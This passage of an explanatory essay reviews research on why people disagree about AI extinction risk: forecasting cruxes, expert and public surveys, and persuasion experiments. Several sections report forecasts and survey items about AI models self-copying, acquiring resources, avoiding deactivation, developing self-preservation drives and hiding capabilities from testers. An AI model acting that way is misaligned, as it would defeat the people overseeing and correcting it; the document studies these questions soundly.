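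A few people did change their minds because of something they had worked out or heard. One skeptic told another participant that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing the skeptic's forecast, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized that the forecast was probably too low already, and multiplied it by ten. Standard Bayesian theory requires this kind of adjustment when a shift is predictable. Another skeptic doubled an estimate simply because most people's were higher.

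Such small changes in belief are not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers classed as "complicated".

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- The two groups had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments.
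- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They had different views of the world that went beyond AI.

### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group summarized the skeptical case much as the skeptics did themselves: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The skeptics summarized the case for concern about as well. They knew, for example, that their opponents thought alignment was a hard technical problem and that competition would make developers careless.

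This makes simple ignorance of the arguments an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, but people can repeat an argument without understanding why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

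### How to measure the value of a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main question. The participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 37 questions, all but one about events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers used the other numbers to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "no".

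Suppose someone at 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of "yes". A "yes" would be good news and lower her estimate to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates have to average out to her present one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A "no" is four times as likely as a "yes", so it moves her estimate only a quarter as far, by 4.7 percentage points compared with 18.8 for a "yes".

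The study's measure of how much a question is worth to one person is called the value of information. It uses a standard formula for the distance between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(new, old) = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old))

This is how much better a forecaster who has adopted the new estimate expects to score under the logarithmic scoring rule than if they had kept the old one. The researchers preferred it to counting percentage points because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

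With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.0536 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the rise to 29.7%. The value of the question is the average of these, again weighted by their chances:

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth about 0.244 to her, so the question is worth about 5% as much as certainty. That is typical of concerned participants, for whom the most informative question for each person was worth a median of 5.3% as much as certainty. For skeptics the median was 9.5%, though certainty would have told most of them little they didn't already believe.

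Some popular topics made no difference to the median person's forecast in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. In a few cases, the wording of the question may have been the reason. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down. But a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of this changed hardly anyone's forecast, partly because some thought such examples would be easy to produce.

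### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

The answer to a question can change two people's forecasts without bringing them closer together. Ideally, it would do both. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so by 2030 their disagreement would be almost gone.

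The best real question was whether METR (the research group whose trial of AI coding tools Cotra discusses) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. In 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, one of two versions of this question would reduce the disagreement more than any other question. The researchers illustrate this with Blake and Yael (both aliases), the pair for whom the question's effect was typical.

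| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers calculate the expected gap using a probability of about 22% for a "yes", a compromise between the two forecasts. This gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%, the source of its headline figure of about 5%.

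Blake's view would hardly change whatever the answer is, so nearly all the change would be in Yael's. A "yes" would drive them further apart. They would come closer only if years passed without anyone finding these abilities, which would make Yael less worried.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect small reductions in disagreement. A forecaster's current estimate is already the average of their possible later estimates, so if Blake and Yael agreed on the chance of a "yes", they could not expect the gap in percentage points to shrink at all. Using Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes", the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, while using Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. The reduction comes entirely from their different forecasts of the test result, and a larger difference produces a larger reduction. For another pair, a skeptic who gave a "yes" a 1% chance and a concerned participant who gave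 it 55%, the question would remove 23% of the disagreement.

Skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect those estimates to change. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later be above 1%. And in 2030, there will still be another 70 years in which a catastrophe might happen.

The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises together, and nobody can simply add up the effects, because many of the events would be related. Events by 2030 could still bring the groups much closer. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes" on the METR question, and two or three independent surprises of that strength would make a skeptic very worried.

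Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Two skeptics said it would raise their estimates to 5%, from 0.02% and 0.5%. One concerned participant would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%, because a system with all these capabilities would probably reveal them to testers only if it was aligned. Like Ruth and Omar in the earlier example, these participants would draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Others may have had different events in mind. A skeptic pointed out that a model could meet the criteria "only barely", while someone who already expects dangerous AI might picture a system that governments cannot turn off.

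### Whose change of mind would count

Each group's most informative question, among those that would be settled by 2030, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved.

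The median concerned participant thought there was a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would change their minds in this way, and would respond by lowering their own estimate from 25% to 6%. That update implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. The median skeptic's ratio was 1, meaning the event would not change their estimate. One skeptic explained that the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently and had not been convincing so far, so a change in their views would not be a reason to follow them. The concerned group gave somewhat more weight to superforecasters, but still much less than to alignment researchers.

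Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence than simply conforming. How much someone can reasonably infer from a group's change of mind depends on how much they trust its judgment. But that trust is itself a background assumption, and it makes agreement harder to reach. Whether the alignment researchers would change their minds was the question most likely to widen the gap between the two groups. If the researchers did not, which both groups thought more likely, the concerned group would become more worried and most skeptics would keep their existing views.

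### Longer horizons and other bad outcomes

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, but disagreed about what would happen next. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450, with three skeptics saying it would never happen.

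Skeptics expected the delay because some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and because robots might take much longer to develop than software. The median skeptic also thought there was a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put this at 4%.

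At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Period | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

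(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

The two groups' forecasts were closer when the question covered more outcomes and a longer period. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the skeptics', but its median for the wider set of outcomes was less than five times as high. The gap shrank mainly because the bad futures that skeptics took seriously were ones in which people survived but lived miserably. Over 1,000 years, the forecasts for the wider set were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, because skeptics thought most of the danger lay after 2100, while the concerned group expected it this century.

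The two groups agreed less than those two totals suggest. The typical skeptic was more optimistic about the next 1,000 years than at least three quarters of the concerned group. It is also hard to know how reliable a forecast for the year 3023 is, because most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that look no more than two years ahead. But the answers show that many skeptics were not complacent. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

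### Differences in worldview

Many of the disagreements went beyond AI and resembled those in published arguments. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, that complicated predictions seldom come true, and that people would respond to danger as it appeared. The concerned group more often compared AI to a more intelligent species, put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI.

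The groups also listed steps differently, as Hanson and Soares do. One concerned participant called the skeptics' approach "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure".

The answers to a question about alignment theory fit this account. If most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed on a theoretical solution by 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change. But experts chosen by the concerned group would have judged whether the solution counted, so skeptics may have been discounting the experts' judgment as well as the theory.

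Background assumptions like these can sometimes change. One concerned participant had been using the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species extinct as a reference class. After checking that record and finding it less bleak than expected, the participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%, without any news about AI.

### Whether the disagreement comes from priors

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the groups began with different priors and then got little new evidence from discussions and online comments. If so, the lack of convergence is what Bayes' rule would predict. But people who were stubborn, or loyal to their friends, would also have ended the project about where they started, so the medians alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

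The institute's choice of participants made convergence less likely. It picked people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how far apart experts or forecasters usually are. The skeptics had also taken part in the 2022 tournament and put the risk below 1% afterward, so the study left out anyone whom that debate had persuaded. With only 11 people in each group, the ranking of most questions could easily have been different with another sample. Views also varied within each group, and by the end the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%.

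The narrow definition of existential catastrophe explains some of the gap. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans do not die out, at least not immediately. But when asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were still 32% and 1%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would kill people on a vast scale, rather than whether a few would survive.

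Differences in knowledge could also matter. Most of the skeptics were not AI specialists, and one said a technical question was completely outside their expertise. Eight weeks of reading may not give someone the understanding that comes from building AI systems. But expertise in AI is different from expertise in predicting humanity's fate, and several concerned participants also had good forecasting records. Nobody knows which background is more useful for a question about 2100.

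The study did not measure social pressure or motivation. Most of the concerned group came through a network of people who already took AI risk seriously, much as Maya's friends did. If they are right, their work is among the most important in history, which is flattering to believe. A superforecaster who moved from 0.1% to 2% would seem to have less at stake, but may still not want to look gullible after building a reputation on careful forecasts.

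People also seemed not to know what would change their minds. Concerned participants said beforehand that most new policies would make little difference to their estimates, but three of them later lowered their estimates because of the political reaction to AI. On one question, about two AI disasters of increasing size, the concerned group's median estimate after a "yes" was 37% when people spent ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent an hour on a version of it. A crux that depends so much on how long people think about it is a poor guide to their background assumptions.

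The better evidence for the role of background assumptions is that participants often expected the same event but drew different conclusions from it. The groups agreed almost exactly on the chance of powerful AI by 2100, yet their estimates of extinction were far apart. Participants also considered what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought this would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI powerful enough to produce such growth would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, others that people must have learned to control it. People disagreed even within the concerned group, where five took the growth as bad news and six as good.

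One way to test the worldview explanation is to ask the same people about a subject unrelated to AI. If those who trust long theoretical arguments about AI also trust them on other subjects, and the skeptics still distrust them, a general background assumption probably explains the disagreement. If the two groups differ only on AI, their social circles or their knowledge of the field is a more likely cause. Rosenberg and colleagues propose research along these lines, and also ask whether people who trust such arguments forecast more accurately.

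## What surveys and survey experiments show about who believes what

Surveys can reach far more people than the 22 in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, and can show whether opinions about AI risk correlate with profession, politics or knowledge of the arguments. In a survey experiment, researchers also show people an argument and compare their estimates before and after.

### Two outlooks among AI experts

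*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The respondents rated nine statements, such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

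People who expected AIs to remain tools tended to think that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated and that humans can simply switch off an AI that misbehaves. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". They roughly match the reference classes used by LeCun (jet engines) and by Yudkowsky and Soares (more intelligent species).

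The two outlooks are tendencies, and many people held parts of both. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Average agreement also differed by profession.

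| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The groups gave similar answers about whether AIs will try to preserve themselves but very different answers about whether people could still turn them off. The sample included at most ten safety researchers, so their averages are rough.

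Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. About 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. People who knew such terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

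The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, which also funded the survey. They know the vocabulary and worry about the risks, so a handful of them could produce much of the correlation. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About 51% of the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew the term.

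If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, reading about the risk should help. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by the engineer Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on opinions. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, but only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per text, so it could detect only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes.

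Some written comments are more informative about background assumptions. One participant objected that the text extrapolated from a graph, which they said "anyone with a scientific brain" knows not to do. Because the complaint was about the method of reasoning, more reading about AI safety would probably not have satisfied this person.

### What AI researchers worry about most

A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), gives a different impression of the field. It reports the answers of 4,260 researchers. A team at University College London invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and about 7.6% responded.

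O'Donovan and colleagues designed their survey partly as a reply to one that AI Impacts ran in 2023, in which 2,778 researchers answered questions about the future of AI. According to Field's summary, roughly 40% of those researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such a probability treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also think it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are and leaves no room for people who see the risks differently. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

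O'Donovan and colleagues' main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk. The researchers call this a corrective to the attention to speculative dangers in AI safety.

This result is evidence against the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures. The question measures which concerns come to mind first and feel most pressing, not how likely researchers think they are. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

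The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the safety category warned that AGI was approaching and that people weren't ready. Together with existential risk (3.4%), these come to 12%, or somewhat less because one answer could fall into several categories. That is more than any single worry on the list, although nearly 25% mentioned some form of misuse or overuse. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting most of the answers by hand, and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgment and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

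About half the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate barely disagreed on this point, since both expected powerful AI by 2100. Some ordinary researchers may be skeptical about catastrophe because they doubt the technology will arrive. However, the survey did not define "AGI", and it predates the last two years of AI progress.

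O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In an earlier survey that O'Donovan's team summarizes, Luye Bao and two co-authors classed 41% of AI scientists as perceiving both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

### Economists and financial risk

People in other professions can mean something else by "AI risk". In late September 2026, Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) began with the Anthropic warnings and p(doom), then turned to the danger that heavy investment in AI could destabilize the economy. The center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, polled its panel of finance experts on that second danger. It did not ask them about extinction, so the poll is not evidence of economists' p(doom).

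In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, John Cochrane of Stanford compares the AI boom to the bet on the internet in 1999 and disagrees that the AI boom puts the economy at risk. Campbell Harvey of Duke is reminded of Lucent and Nortel, telecommunications suppliers of the same period, but notes that Nvidia's finances are much stronger.

Several economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also reasoned from past economies, doubting that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10% or more a year because none ever has. Some thought extreme outcomes, including existential ones, were possible if AI advanced quickly. Using historical growth rates is standard in economics and sound for most forecasts. Whether it is sound here depends on whether AI breaks the pattern, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about.

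### Politics, trust and social position

In the United States, the link between party and concern about AI has reversed since 2021. If political temperament shaped people's priors about AI, that link should have been fairly steady. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025 the parties were nearly equal, at 50% and 51%, according to Tech Brew (2025). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

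Those questions differ, but answers about extinction have changed in the same direction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome in 2023. The latest figures are 61% and 44%.

A general outlook such as conservative caution about change can't explain this, because liberals and conservatives presumably didn't take on each other's outlooks in three years. People may be taking cues from their party, or judging AI by the companies and politicians they associate with it. The Trump administration has favored fast AI development, which could have made liberals more suspicious of it. The polls don't test these explanations. Liberals and conservatives might also have drawn different conclusions from the same news, as Ruth and Omar did.

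*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of American survey data, finds that trust and perceived risk both predict support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. People who trusted private companies more were less likely to support a slowdown. The paper also distinguishes between trust in companies, in government, and in AI itself. This distinction matters for the assumption that institutions respond well to danger, because a person might expect a great deal from regulators and nothing from AI companies, or the reverse.

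*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. Women and people with lower incomes worried more about AI's negative effects. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that well-off people see AI as part of a system that works for them. But these effects include job losses, which threaten some people much more than others, so the pattern may have little to do with views on extinction risk. When the team tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. The team are campaigners looking for messages that mobilize the public, and people can believe a message without being mobilized by it.

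Research on personality has a similar limitation. *Attitudes towards AI* introduces a questionnaire that scores people on a single scale from aversion to enthusiasm, and the paper relates those scores to personality traits. A safety researcher who uses AI all day and fears it will cause human extinction would be hard to place on that scale.

Having worked in the technology industry seems to make little difference to fears of extinction. In a YouGov survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

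### Why a correlation cannot show how a prior formed

Suppose a survey of 1,000 machine learning researchers produced these numbers.

| | Have read AI safety research | Have not |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about extinction | 60 | 90 |
| Not worried | 40 | 810 |

Of those who have read the research, 60% are worried, compared with 10% of those who haven't. Reading the arguments seems to convince people, and that could explain the difference. Perhaps 100 of the 1,000 researchers were worried at first, and a random tenth of the 1,000 then read the research. Ten of these readers were already worried, and the arguments convinced 50 of the other 90.

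But the same table could arise even if the arguments convinced nobody. Perhaps 150 people were worried from the start, and worried people were more likely to look for research on the subject. If 60 of those 150 and 40 of the other 850 did so, the survey would produce the same numbers.

In the first case, the researchers' opinions are posteriors that reflect the arguments. In the second, they are priors that the arguments didn't change, and the agreement among readers is no more informative than the agreement among MathiasKB's Effective Samaritans. Surveying everyone once can't distinguish the two cases. Investigators would have to ask people for their views before they started reading, or randomly assign what they read, as Field did on a small scale.

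Both processes probably operate, and they affect skeptics as well. Someone who expects AI to do good is more likely to build a career in it, and may later find it unpleasant to change their mind. In the University College London survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a survey by the Office for National Statistics. The researchers' knowledge of the technology might explain the difference, but so might their choice of career.

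Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. With response rates around 10%, even a modest difference in willingness to reply could distort them. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as others, a survey would find 25% worried when the true share was about 14%.

### Five hundred people and eleven arguments

Experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers decide which arguments people see. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

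In the first round, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who ran the polls, came to suspect that the counterarguments printed under each argument were causing this. Among participants who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates went up slightly overall. In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, and the difference between the number of rises and falls could plausibly be due to chance.

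It isn't necessarily irrational that counterarguments could reverse the direction in which people changed their views, though one reader called it embarrassing. Someone with a vague impression that AI is dangerous learns something by finding out that the case for danger has well-known objections. An argument can also lower people's estimates by being weaker than they expected. The reversal is more worrying for anyone who wants to measure an argument's strength, because the result depends on what else is on the page.

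The answer format affected participants' estimates even before they had read an argument. Some typed a number, some used a slider and some clicked a button for a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates. According to Young, buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Estimates made with the slider changed more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

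One of the eleven arguments was a control. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates. Perhaps they rated whether they believed the claim about music, which is quite believable, rather than how well it supported the conclusion. If so, their ratings of the other arguments may not measure how well those arguments supported the conclusion either.

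The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although public warnings rely on it heavily. It rested on experts giving extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". Participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. A reader pointed out that an expert figure of 5% would give such people a reason to lower their estimates. The same figure would alarm the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics, whose median estimate was close to 0.1%.

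Other answers made little sense however they are interpreted. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then changed their answer from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy, done without careful analysis or error checking. Participants who saw counterarguments took part in different rounds from those who didn't, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

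### An audience at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

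Attendees twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded, each time choosing one of seven ranges. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range (midpoints 50% and 70%), which exaggerates the change because a median of this kind can only move from one range to another. Most attendees (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and six moved down.

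People who knew less about the subject changed more.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about it at all.)

This is roughly what we would expect from Bayes' rule if the talk contained real evidence. Newcomers hadn't heard the arguments before, while people at expert level had, so for them the likelihood ratio was near 1. But newcomers may also be more suggestible, which would produce the same table. Kestin and Soares propose that experts were better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. Only two of the ten experts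 changed their answers, so there is little change to explain.

Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and their starting median was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, though their answers were anonymous. The study had no comparison group that heard a skeptic, and nobody surveyed the attendees again a month later.

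Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 favoring the hypothesis that attendees who changed their answers were more likely to go up than down, over the hypothesis that both directions were equally likely. This ratio doesn't measure how strongly the talk supported the claim that AI is dangerous. For someone who went from 50% to 70%, the arguments had an implied likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which would move a skeptic only from 0.1% to 0.23%.

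Field found that people who knew more about AI safety worried more, but the Harvard results did not show this pattern. Among the Harvard attendees, familiarity had no significant correlation with estimates before the talk, and afterward the more familiar people gave lower estimates. Selection could explain the difference. In a general sample of machine learning experts, those who know the safety literature include people who work on safety because they are worried. Most people who came to hear Soares were already worried, including newcomers to the subject.

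### Whether people have a prior before someone asks

A person with a settled prior about extinction should give about the same probability however the question is put. By that standard, many members of the public don't have one. In the public survey that accompanied the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 5% when answering in percentages. When the organizers asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was one in 30 million. Changing the form of the question changed the median by a factor of 1.5 million, far more than any disagreement between experts about the evidence on AI could justify.

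The general direction of people's opinions is much steadier. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys with different wording. When Pew offered a middle option, 37% took it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. The size of each group depended on the available answers, but in all five surveys more people were negative than positive. Field's results fit this too, because experts' views on switches, goals and catastrophe went together, which wouldn't have happened if they had invented each answer separately.

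People's survey answers can also have little connection with the rest of what they think. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 American voters, of whom 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Yet only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not list it. Some may think extinction is far away, or that voting won't prevent it. Others may have meant only that AI worries them. In a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about such a threat without thinking it likely.

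Most plausibly, people have a fairly stable attitude to AI, and perhaps some background assumptions about technology and institutions, but turn these into a number only when someone asks. They then rely on whatever cues are available, such as the ranges offered as answers and the last figure they heard. If so, a survey's average p(doom) is a poor guide to the public's priors, and a change of a few points after reading an argument may not mean that anyone's beliefs have changed.

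Specialists who have argued about AI risk for years, by contrast, have had time to make their estimates consistent with their other beliefs. Even so, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate gave quite different answers about AI disasters after ten minutes and after an hour. People may also keep an estimate they have repeated in public for years because changing it would be awkward.

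Asking the same people several times, in different formats and months apart, would help show who has a prior worth asking about. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a panel that returns to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves, including one described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If the panel also varied the format, someone who gave 5% as a percentage and one in 20 as odds would probably have such a prior, while someone who gave 5% and one in 30 million would not, even if they sincerely held both answers.

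## How views changed when AI progress outran forecasts

AI has improved faster since 2022 than most forecasters expected, and many of them had recorded their expectations. Their records show whose assumptions about progress were more accurate, and whether people revised their views after being surprised.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and experts had debated long-run dangers. Four of these concerned how well AI would do on difficult tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group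 had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. To see how much this should count in the experts' favor, we can treat each group as a single forecaster with its own view of AI progress. The experts gave the Olympiad outcome an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the likelihood ratio for that outcome is about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but that assumes the outcomes were independent, and the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. The right figure is probably closer to 3.7. With that ratio, someone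 who had thought the two views equally plausible would become about 79% confident in the experts' view.

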